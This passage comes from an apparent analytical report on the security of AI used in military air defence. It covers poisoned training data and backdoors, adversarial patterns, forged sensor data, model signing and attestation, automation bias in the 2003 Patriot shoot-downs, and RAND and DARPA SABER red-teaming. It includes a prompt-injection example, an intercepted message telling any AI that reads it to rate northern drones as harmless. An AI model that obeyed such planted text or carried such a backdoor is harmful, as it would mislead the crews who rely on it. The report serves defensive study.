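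The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* states that access controls and encryption do not adequately address poisoned training data, which needs filtering. The filter that Liezenga and colleagues built learns to reconstruct ordinary pictures and flags any picture with a region it reconstructs badly. On the military collection, it gave a randomly chosen poisoned picture a higher suspicion score than a clean one 94% of the time. PAD, one of the patch-removal methods described earlier, did so 90% of the time. The filter examined regions exactly the size of the patch, which probably helped. It would be unlikely to flag a picture of a person with an umbrella, because nothing in it looks out of place.

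A component list, or AI bill of materials, names the datasets, base models and software libraries that went into a product, with their versions. If a library turns out to be compromised, the army can look up which vehicles contain it instead of asking every supplier. However, the list is only the supplier's statement, so the army cannot use it to find components that the supplier left out or did not know about.

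The developer then signs the finished model and each update, using the same kind of digital signature that protects B's reports. A valid signature proves that the signer approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is clean. NCSC-NZ warns that such checks verify data only against its source and miss any changes made before publication. If the developer signs a backdoored model, every vehicle will accept it as genuine. The signature's value therefore depends on the tests done before signing, and NCSC-NZ recommends a registry of versions that have passed them.

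### Checks on the vehicle's computer

Secure start-up extends signature checking to the vehicle. When A's computer switches on, a small program fixed in its hardware checks the signature of the next program before running it. That program checks the operating system, which checks the tracker and the model. If a check fails, the computer either halts or starts in a reduced mode. NCSC-NZ calls this measure verified boot and recommends it along with signed drivers and firmware.

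Secure start-up checks that the computer starts with approved software. Designers have to make sure that these checks cover the model, because it is a data file and a substitute could load if the checks ended with the operating system. Secure start-up also does little to detect tampering after the computer has started. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the running tracker can alter it in memory, and the change can last until the next restart.

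Attestation lets a command post or another vehicle check the result from a distance. As A's computer starts, it calculates a hash H of each component and passes it to a security chip, which updates a running record:

new record = H(old record, H(component))

The final record depends on every component and on their order, so changing a single weight in the model changes the record. The command post sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the record, using a key that never leaves the chip. The post then compares the record with the one for the approved software. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an earlier correct answer.

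If the chip is sound, attestation proves which software the computer loaded. A backdoored model still passes if the army has approved it. A harmless vehicle that missed an update fails, so a failure should trigger a neutral warning, such as "software not confirmed", as an invalid message code should.

Both checks rely on the hardware, so an attacker with tools and time may try to bypass them. Anti-tamper measures include seals, storage that only the vehicle's own chip can decrypt, and sensors that erase the keys when someone opens the casing. A broken seal proves that someone has opened the casing, but an intact one is weaker evidence that nobody has, because an intruder may have replaced it. Erasing the keys can also keep a captured model secret, but a blast or a failing battery might trigger the erasure in combat and leave the crew without their adviser.

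### Going back to a known version

When a model turns out to be bad, the crew needs an earlier one that works. Suppose poisoned pictures entered the training data in March, the army installed new models in April, May and June, and an analyst found the pictures in late June. Going back to May's model would not remove the backdoor. The provenance record shows that February's model is the last one trained without those pictures. A successful rollback proves only that the vehicle is running the older model, so testers still have to confirm that it is fit for use against the drones in use in June.

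An attacker can misuse rollback by sending an old update with a valid signature and a known flaw. Vehicles can guard against this by refusing any version number lower than the one installed, but that rule would also block a legitimate return to February's model. The developer can solve this by signing February's weights again under a new, higher number. The army should rehearse this because the process requires the signing key, the old file and a working connection to every vehicle.

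### Retraining during a war

Without retraining, a model quickly goes out of date when the enemy repaints its vehicles or arms its decoys. The obvious remedy is to retrain it on pictures from the front, but the enemy decides what many of those pictures show and can therefore influence what the model learns.

An enemy can poison training data without breaking into anything. Suppose it paints a white triangle on every decoy for two months. Crews photograph the decoys and label them correctly, and the retrained model learns that a triangle means "decoy". The enemy then paints triangles on armed drones so that the model will classify them as decoys. Every training label was true, and all the records and signatures are valid. The National Academies list camouflage and deception among the ways to poison training data, and call the risk an inherent trade-off of retraining on operational data that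 includes an adversary's input. Developers can check for this problem by adding and removing conspicuous markings in test pictures to see whether the model's labels change.

More frequent retraining also gives an attacker more attempts. If the attacker tries to poison every retraining and the checks stop 99 attempts in 100, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds within a year is 1% with yearly retraining and 41% with weekly retraining.

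NSA's guidance requires verification each time new data enters a model. It also suggests, as a rule of thumb, treating slow deterioration as a sign of drift in the data and abrupt change as a sign of poisoning. The rule is less reliable in war, where a new type of enemy drone can lower accuracy overnight without any tampering. It also can't detect a backdoor before someone uses it, because the backdoor causes no change until then.

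NSA also suggests adding enough clean data that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. The later results from Souly and colleagues cast doubt on this, at least for language models, because far more clean text did not prevent the backdoor from forming. Continued training on clean text after the poisoning weakened the backdoor, but slowly and to differing degrees. Routine retraining may therefore weaken a backdoor without reliably removing it.

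A more promising check is to keep the old model running beside the new one and have people examine the objects they classify differently. NCSC-NZ recommends comparing models trained on different data for much the same reason. In the triangle example, a model from before the decoys appeared would not treat the marking as a sign that an object is harmless. Many disagreements will not come from tampering, because the new model is supposed to recognise things that the old one doesn't. Installing the update on a few vehicles first would also limit the damage, though an attacker can wait until every vehicle has it.

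American policy is pushing for both speed and security. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* describes a January 2026 Pentagon memorandum that calls for AI adoption at "wartime speeds" and sets a 30-day requirement for "AI Model Parity". The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) covers every AI system the department operates and is meant for use alongside the department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. It acknowledges that a system may change continuously as its training data changes. But it leaves organisations to choose the measures that suit them, and does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation.

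Congress has since ordered the Pentagon, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), to set a department-wide policy by mid-June 2026 against threats that include model tampering and supply-chain attacks, and to report on current practice by 31 August. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) adds a security framework for contractors that must cover data poisoning, counterfeit parts and insiders. The Pentagon must weigh these protections against slower development and, as far as feasible, build the framework on its existing cyber certification scheme for contractors. In July 2026 it suspended that scheme's second phase, which had been due to start in November, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

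Practice is uneven even on simpler points, such as monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them at an early stage. Officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

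## Wrong recommendations and the people who act on them

A false echo, a forged bearing and a backdoored image model all affect the crew through the AI adviser's ranked list. The harm depends on how much they change the list and whether the crew notices the error before acting.

### How one bad input changes the ranking

Suppose the adviser in vehicle A ranks tracks with a simple formula (the formula and its numbers are invented):

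priority = 1,000 × probability that the track is hostile × possible harm / seconds to arrival

Possible harm is scored from 1 to 10. Vehicle A has two interceptors, and the adviser recommends using them against the two targets with the highest priorities, provided these priorities exceed 10. Drone 1 is the drone from the running example.

| Track | Seconds to arrival | Probability hostile | Possible harm | Priority |
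|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1, from the north | 160 | 0.80 | 5 | 25.0 |
| Drone 2, from the west | 150 | 0.72 | 5 | 24.0 |
| Friendly jet returning to base | 60 | 0.01 | 8 | 1.3 |

Each drone gets an interceptor. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Error | Changed input | New priority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False range | Drone 1 appears at 8.5 km, 170 seconds away | 23.5 | Drone 2 moves to the top |
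| Wrong label, "bird" | Drone 1's probability falls to 0.10 | 3.1 | Drone 1 gets no interceptor |
| Lost IFF reply | The jet's probability rises to 0.20 | 26.7 | The jet moves to the top and drone 2 gets no interceptor |
| False echo | A new track appears, 60 seconds away, probability 0.60, harm 5 | 50.0 | One interceptor flies at nothing and drone 2 gets none |

The false range, though wrong by only 6%, reverses the order of the two drones. This does no harm while there are two interceptors. If there were only one, it would go to drone 2 instead of drone 1, although the true priorities were so close that there was little reason to prefer either.

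Identity errors do more damage. Losing the IFF reply multiplies the jet's priority by 20. The adviser still assigns an 80% probability that the jet is friendly, but the jet's speed and the harm it could do put it at the top of the ranking. Only a separate rule about identity would stop this formula from recommending firing at an aircraft that is probably friendly.

Software can test how stable a ranking is by varying each input within its stated uncertainty. This works for accidental errors but not for deception. The tracker gives drone 1's range to within 17 m, and varying the range by that much changes the drone's priority by less than 0.1, so the false range of 8.5 km would appear as reliable as the true one. A better test is to leave out one sensor at a time and see whether the order changes. Without A's radar, the two cameras would put drone 1 back at 8 km and at the top of the list,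 and the crew would see that the ranking depends on a single sensor.

### Advisers that read text

An adviser that uses a language model may take in messages, intelligence reports and pictures and write its recommendation in sentences. A programmer can list every input to a formula more easily than every input to such an adviser. The model receives its operator's instructions and the material it reads as one input, and nothing in its design reliably keeps the two apart. In a prompt injection attack, an adversary exploits this by adding text to the material that the model treats as an instruction. For example, an intercepted radio message might contain an instruction for any AI that reads it to rate drones from the north as harmless.

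The adversary doesn't need to access the model or calculate an adversarial example. Signatures don't help much, because an intelligence officer who forwards the intercepted message signs it properly.

Models that accept images can also take instructions from them. Jan Clusmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that instructions hidden in medical images, some barely visible to a person, could make all four models they tested overlook diseased tissue. Text painted on a distant drone, like any printed pattern, would be too small to read. Documents and photographs that the adviser processes at full resolution are a more likely route for such instructions.

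Developers have tried training models to give the operator's instructions priority, marking untrusted text, and scanning it with a second model. These defences do much worse when the attacker knows about them. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their method to each. They broke most of the defences in more than 90% of attempts, although most had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations. The models in these tests are older than today's best ones, which may do better.

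A more robust approach limits what injected text can do. In a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, one model plans the work from the operator's request alone, while another reads the untrusted text but cannot start any action. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% without the protection. In a similar air-defence adviser, the language model would fill in a form with the time, place, type and number of aircraft, and ordinary code would calculate the priorities. Injected text could no longer make the adviser ignore the north, but it could still make the model enter "bird" as the type, which is the wrong label in the table above.

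Armed forces are known to use language models mainly for documents, planning and searching intelligence. The Pentagon opened a chatbot service to its staff in December 2025, and NATO said that the version of the Maven Smart System it bought that year includes language models. Maven combines data for finding and choosing targets. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the war against Iran to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. It also notes that most military decision aids are still in research and development.

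The public descriptions of Ceretron, Nexus and the TRML-4D radar do not mention a language model that ranks air tracks, though Hensoldt plans to add language models to MDOcore. Prompt injection is a well-documented weakness of language models, but there is no public record of anyone using it against an air-defence post.

### Protecting the recommendation

Designers can add protections between the adviser's output and the crew's decision, whatever kind of model the adviser uses. The simplest is to sign each recommendation, as vehicle B signs its reports, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed on the way to the screen. A log should also record the inputs, the model's version, what the screen showed and what the crew did, so that investigators can distinguish a false echo from altered software. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that investigators often had too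 little data to establish exactly why American Patriot batteries had fired on friendly aircraft in 2003.

The display can show where each part of a track came from and how old it is. For drone 1 it might read "range: A's radar, 1 second; bearing: B's camera, 12 seconds; IFF: no reply, last reply from a friendly aircraft 3 hours ago". The last entry shows the crew that the IFF may not be working, in which case they can't infer anything from the lack of a reply. This might have helped the crew of the Gettysburg, who wrongly believed that their IFF was working.

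Confidence figures help only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the tracks the adviser labels "80% hostile" turn out to be hostile. Testers can check this on past cases. If only 300 of 500 such tracks were hostile, the true rate is 60% and the adviser is overconfident. But calibration holds only for conditions like those in the test, and an adversary can change the conditions, for example by creating a false echo that behaves like a real drone and so receives the same confidence figure as one.

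Fixed rules are ordinary code that the model cannot override. One might forbid any recommendation to fire on a track with a valid IFF reply, and another might require a hostile probability of at least 0.5. The second rule would have kept the friendly jet off the list but not the false echo, whose hostile probability was 0.60. Rules can also be too strict. If the adviser may recommend firing only when two sensors agree, it cannot recommend firing on a low drone that only a camera can see. The rules also need protection, because anyone who can edit them doesn't need to deceive the model.

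When the picture becomes doubtful, the crew needs a simpler way to work, such as ranking by one trusted sensor or plotting tracks by hand. Falling back to the radar alone makes sense if the data link has failed, but not if the radar is under attack, so the crew must be able to choose which fallback to use. They also need practice. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, warns in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operators who rarely control a system themselves lose the skill and react slowly when they have to take over.

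### When most warnings are wrong

Software that looks for false tracks can be accurate and still give mostly wrong warnings. Suppose that one track in 1,000 is false, and that the software warns about 95% of false tracks and 2% of genuine ones. Among 100,000 tracks, it would warn about 95 of the 100 false ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 genuine ones. Only 95 of its 2,093 warnings, or about 4.5%, would be right.

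During an actual attack, the same detector becomes far more trustworthy.

| False tracks | False tracks caught, per 100,000 tracks | Genuine tracks flagged | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 1,800 | 84% |

A crew that has learned over quiet months that 21 of every 22 warnings are wrong will probably ignore them on the day when most are right. The total number of warnings can help the crew recognise that day, since it rises from about 21 per 1,000 tracks in the first row to about 113 in the last. The crew would learn more from a display of this rise than from any single warning.

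The table optimistically assumes that the detector works equally well during an attack. Aircraft then turn harder and jamming leaves gaps, both of which can trigger false alarms. If the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 10%, the share of correct warnings in the last row falls from 84% to 51%. An adversary may also trigger warnings for a week so that the crew turns the detector off before the real deception begins.

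A second detector helps a great deal if its false alarms have different causes from the first's. If both detectors have the same accuracy and a warning requires both, they catch 90% of false tracks and flag only 0.04% of genuine ones, so 69% of warnings in the quiet case are right. But if a sharp turn sets off both detectors, requiring both does little to reduce false alarms. A sensible arrangement is to have a single alarm start an automatic check, such as pointing a camera at the track, and to interrupt the crew only if doubt remains.

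### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft despite having people at the controls. Militaries often present the person who approves each shot as the final safeguard against such errors. The Patriot's software was not a trained AI model, but it identified tracks and either recommended or started engagements, so its crews were in much the same position as crews advised by AI.

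On 23 March 2003, local time, an air defence battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. According to The Register's (2004) summary, the British defence ministry found that the system had wrongly identified the Tornado as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The ministry also found that the aircraft's IFF had failed and that the battery's inexperienced troops relied heavily on technology.

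Commanders then wanted an extra human check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Later, radio interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. A battalion-level officer ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no missile to intercept, the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This was a deadlier case of the false echo in the table. The human check failed because the officer didn't know, or forgot, that the order would trigger a launch.

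*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, adds that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification. This doesn't fit Hawley's account of the F/A-18, so it presumably refers to the Tornado. Such errors are examples of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies.

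The crews had been trained to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills needed to follow all air traffic. The Defense Science Board also found that the IFF mode then in use performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links even to its own headquarters.

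The crews were also using a system built for heavy missile attacks in airspace where most of the traffic was friendly, which is the alarm problem with the roles reversed. In 30 days they engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two mistaken shoot-downs amount to one in roughly 20,000 sorties, but they made up two of the 11 engagements.

*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on contractors and procurement officials, arguing that they set operators up to fail by hearing from them only late in development, when changes were expensive. It quotes Hawley's recollection that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. It also describes a 1991 failure in which a timing error in the software kept a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. No approval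 step could have caught this failure, because the operators had no recommendation to review. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but had not treated it as urgent.

People can also overrule a system that is right. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to CSET, the ship's combat system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. *Machine Failing* also counts this case as partly a failure of software development. Both accounts can be true, because a display can show the right information and still be easy to misread under stress.

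### Experiments on following bad advice

Accidents show that people sometimes approve wrong recommendations, but not how often. Horowitz and Kahn measured this with 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft, with some features partly or wholly hidden, and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the participant could change the answer. People with a moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to switch after advice from the AI, with an estimated probability of up to 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and 16% for those with the most.

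Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or younger from the earlier survey. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
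| The same, estimated for rounds in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The study's headline figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all rounds, including those with correct advice. The rates in the third row are more relevant to a crew under attack and are about twice as high, though the cadets still resisted more than nine times in ten.

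The last row, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, probably exaggerates how widely people distrusted good advice. The cadets' 516 rounds nearly match the number of easy rounds in which they received AI advice, so the figure seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had no reason to switch.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits the cadets' training, but the experiment did not test the effect of training. Nobody assigned some cadets to take a course and others to skip it, and the cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%. The cadets' result is also based on only 20 errors. Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

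People may also follow wrong recommendations from real advisers more often than they did in the experiment, where the adviser was wrong in half of its possible conditions. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate. A crew whose adviser has been right 500 times in a row has less reason to question the next recommendation, and an adversary can wait until then to tamper with it.

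The description of the adviser also affected cadets, who switched in 8.5% of rounds when the source of the advice was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. An honest account of an adviser's limits can therefore make trained people more careful, although a false one could presumably make them less careful.

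The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. An interface that requires one button press to approve a shot but four menus to reject it therefore favours approval.

### Speed and judgement

The same Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft also protected coalition troops. According to the Defense Science Board, they engaged all nine missiles that threatened their assigned areas, eight successfully and one probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Hawley sharply criticizes how the Army used automatic mode, but he still thinks defending against many ballistic missiles at once requires a high level of automation because people could not keep up.

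Too much control can also weaken air defence. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took the Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more missiles came. Waves of drones create the same time pressure when they leave less than a second for each drone. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, calls a human in the loop one of the main protections against attacks on AI, but points out that this may sacrifice the speed for which a force bought the AI.

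The case for human judgement is that people and models fail in different ways. David Danks, a philosopher writing in IEEE Spectrum, argues that people easily recognise things that adversarial examples hide from a model, such as a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it. A person who sees the original camera image may therefore catch a mislabelled drone. Danks adds that this check fails when people see only the AI's conclusions or have no time to look at the evidence. It also fails when the deception affects the sensor itself. If a repeater has pulled a radar track off its target, the operator sees the same false range as the adviser. The operator can still add information from outside the system, such as a flight schedule or a voice on the radio.

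Whether a human check reduces errors depends on how often the recommendations are wrong. Suppose an officer stops nine in ten wrong recommendations but also overrules 2% of the right ones. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the officer prevents 9 errors and adds about 20. If an attack makes 200 of them wrong, the officer prevents 180 errors and adds 16. A check that seems to do more harm than good in normal operation can therefore be very valuable during an attack, as long as the officer can still recognise the wrong recommendations, which a good deception makes harder. Some errors also matter more than others. Saving nine friendly aircraft may well justify delaying 20 shots at cheap drones, but not 20 shots at missiles heading for a barracks.

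This favours setting the level of automation by target and situation instead of for the whole system. Software could fire automatically at fast missiles in airspace closed to friendly aircraft, while a person with a second source of information would decide on any track that might be a crewed aircraft. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control over major actions. These rules depend on correct identification, so an adversary who can make a jet look like a missile can have it treated as a target for automatic fire.

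A person who approves shots also needs the skill to refuse one. Hawley warns that without enough training, a system with a person at the controls is in practice fully automatic. Hawley recommends training on difficult cases until crews know when to trust the system, and notes that after 2003 the Army added incidents like the shoot-downs to its courses without lengthening them much. Drills could include false tracks planted by a red team, so that crews first see a convincing deception in training rather than in combat.

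## How far the attacks have been shown to work in the field

An attack that works on recorded data may fail outdoors, and one that works against a parked car may fail against a crew with a second sensor. Published evidence meets one of three standards of proof. The lowest is a test on a dataset or in a simulation, where researchers control everything the model receives. The next is a controlled physical trial, where a real sensor records a real object or signal, but the researchers choose the distance, the weather and usually the model. The highest is a real attacker's use of the method against a system in service while its operators try to stop it.

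| Attack | Highest standard reached in public | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Use in war | How often AI, rather than a crew, takes them for armed drones |
| False satellite navigation signals | Use against ships and aircraft in service | Effect on a fused air-defence picture |
| False radar echoes | Use in war, over decades | Success rates against current trackers |
| Forged position messages | Trials with inexpensive radios | Confirmed cases in real traffic |
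| Printed adversarial patterns | Physical trials | A moving target and a crew that fights back |
| One object that fools several kinds of sensor | A few physical trials | Any test on a military system |
| Adversarial examples against radar classifiers | Simulation | Any test over the air |
| Backdoors and poisoned training data | Datasets, with some trials of physical triggers | A confirmed military case |
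| Prompt injection | Tests on general-purpose models | Any test on an air-defence adviser |

The methods with the strongest evidence of working in the field are mostly older than modern AI and deceive the sensor instead of the model. The striped paint on Russian vehicles comes closest to an exception, but there are no published figures for how often it works.

An attack that works well in the laboratory can work much less often in the field. In an invented example, a printed pattern hides a vehicle in 90% of altered photographs. The attacker has a good enough copy of the model 50% of the time, the pattern survives printing and weather 50% of the time, and the camera passes at a suitable distance and angle 40% of the time. The attack then works on 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 9%, of passes. If the attacker steals the model and knows the camera's route, the rate rises to 45%. The laboratory figure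 is an upper limit only for one method used alone, so an enemy who combines several methods could exceed it.

### RAND's case for a smaller risk

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) argued that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less military risk than academic research implies. Their report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, was produced for the Pentagon by the research organisation RAND. They imagined an American force searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted signals, with AI sorting the data and people reviewing what it finds. They reasoned that the attacker needs too much knowledge, the routes to the sensor are impractical, cheaper tricks work better, and sensor fusion weakens any attacks that remain.

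The team's own experiment gives the first premise little support. They trained a small model on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object. They then computed faint changes to the pictures, varying how much information the attacker had.

| What the attacker knows | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Neither the training data nor the model's design | 18% |
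| Training data only | 16% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| The exact model | 8% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so even the least informed attacker made the model nearly useless. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that the attacker's practice model closely resembled the target. Blurring the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera raised the target model's accuracy under attack only from 18% to 20%.

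Later tests also show that attacks can work against models they were not designed for. The printed patterns, for example, hid about half of the vehicles from such detectors. Attacks transfer less well to a different type of sensor, as TNO found with its infrared patterns. An attacker can therefore probably succeed without the defender's model but needs data similar to what the defender's sensors record.

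RAND tested a proposed defence that divided the training data among three models and kept two in reserve in case the enemy stole the first. Each model had less data to learn from, and its accuracy under attack fell to between 10% and 12%, worse than the 18% the full model scored under the same attack.

### Distance and cheaper tricks

The evidence for the second premise is better because it comes from outdoor tests. The team drove a Jeep through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from up to about 120 m. They put printed patterns on the vehicle and along its route, and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of all three detectors. When they added the patterns digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed versions stopped working once the drone was above about 30 m, because its camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

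The trial involved a single vehicle, and the detectors were imperfect to begin with. Two were not built for desert scenes, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building. The effect of distance is still convincing, because later tests with other patterns also found it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against a surveillance aircraft many kilometres away.

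They also calculate that a pattern that works in 99% of frames would still fail about once every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames a second. Successive frames are not independent, so the time between failures could be considerably longer.

RAND considered it infeasible for a moving vehicle to carry a useful pattern on its roof or in its paint, but newer results weaken that premise at short range. The patterns that Long and colleagues tested have since worked on parked cars at up to 90 or 100 m, although Di and colleagues found a much weaker effect on a full-size car than in digital tests. Small drones and vehicle cameras often work at such distances. RAND's conclusion still seems right for an air-defence camera viewing a small drone several kilometres away.

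For the third premise, the team compared a sophisticated attack with crude ones on recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. Software identified the right speaker 82% of the time. A computed change that listeners could not hear reduced this to 70%, while added static reduced it to 56% and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The computed attack was at a disadvantage because its designers had built it to fool transcription software, not speaker recognition. A statistical analysis of the recordings clearly revealed the crude changes but not the computed one.

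The radar evidence is more persuasive. In a simulation, reflectors placed on vehicles cut a detector's score from 57% to 32%, but retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%. A transmitter that inserts false information into a radar image can fool people as well as software, so an enemy who has one gains little by designing the signal to fool only AI.

Russia has sent thousands of decoys into Ukraine, which also supports the premise that a sensible enemy will try simple tricks before computed adversarial patterns. So does Woo and Lee's digital test, in which a random pattern on a car's roof had most of the effect of a computed one. But even if the enemy tries simple tricks first, a crew is no safer if cheap decoys make it waste its interceptors.

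### Fusion and the attacks RAND left out

Zhang and colleagues did not test the fourth premise. They reasoned that a pattern printed to fool a camera would not fool a radar or a receiver, and they used a road accident that involved no attack to show that fusion has to be done well. In March 2018 an Uber test car with radar, lidar and a camera killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded her track history each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a majority vote among sensors may fail, and recommend software that keeps a continuous track of an object however it is classified.

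Later tests only partly support the premise. The cross-checks that Walter and colleagues tried at sea worked well only against a lone false contact, and the camera-radar models tested in October 2026 relied heavily on the camera. RAND's statement that adversarial attacks affect only one kind of sensor is also out of date, because researchers have since designed patterns and objects that interfere with several kinds at once.

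The RAND argument covers much less than the report's title suggests and omits some of the most serious risks in air defence. Zhang and colleagues left decoys and other false objects to future work. They excluded attacks through computer networks because the enemy would first have to break in, and they did not examine poisoned training data.

Once someone has noticed an attack, RAND expects countermeasures to take days to weeks to develop and hours to install as software. That delay is acceptable in a long search for a hidden asset, but an attack on an air-defence post may only have to work for one night.

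### DARPA's SABER programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, shares RAND's doubts about laboratory results. But RAND judges the risk from one kind of attack to be small, while DARPA considers the evidence too thin to estimate the risk at all. DARPA's *SABER* page states that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". DARPA was seeking backing for a research programme when it took this position, but the gaps in the table above support it.

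The programme's full name is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness. It is unrelated to the SABER method for detecting dishonest vehicles described earlier. The programme aims to build a red team, a group of testers authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, and to try the team on equipment that could enter service within one to three years.

DARPA's 2025 call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, sets out two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. The vehicle will probably have visible-light and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, lidar and radar. In the second, it tries to make rotary-wing drones fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. The drones will probably have only the two kinds of camera. Each exercise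 has four experiments. The first uses existing tools to set a baseline, and the other three measure how much new tools improve on it.

The red team may alter the surroundings, interfere with sensors, poison training data or break into computers, provided the effect passes through the AI. Hacking the steering directly does not count. The team receives no passwords or ready-made backdoors, but the amount of information it gets will vary. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists four levels:

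- **White-box:** the team knows the model completely.
- **Grey-box:** it knows part of it.
- **Black-box:** it can typically send the model inputs and see its answers.
- **Hidden-box:** it presumably lacks even that.

Comparing the levels on the same vehicle would test RAND's first premise far better than tiny pictures can.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) gives the formula for scoring the red team. Bastian is an army officer and manages the programme.

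effectiveness = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. In an invented example, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and a vehicle normally averages 20 km/h. A cheap attack slows it to 12 km/h, with P = 0.6, T = 0.4 and C = 0.2, and scores 2.2. An expensive attack slows it to 8 km/h, with P = 0.4, T = 0.9 and C = 0.8, and scores only 1.6.

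The formula gives higher scores to attacks that an enemy could afford to repeat, which corrects a common weakness of academic work. A defender still needs to see P separately, because a state may be willing to pay for an expensive attack on an important target. Bastian's slides also describe the inverse of the score as a proxy for security risk, although a more damaging attack makes the inverse smaller.

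Three lead contractors are publicly known. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports contracts of $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin and $3.9 million for BAE Systems. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May to lead work on physical attacks, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner.

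DARPA does not appear to have published any SABER results by early December 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates BAE's award to 1 February. If the 24-month schedule started then, the ground-vehicle exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. Even complete results would not fully cover air defence, because neither exercise tests a radar-led post or an adviser that ranks threats, and the programme excludes language models.

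### What a sound test would measure

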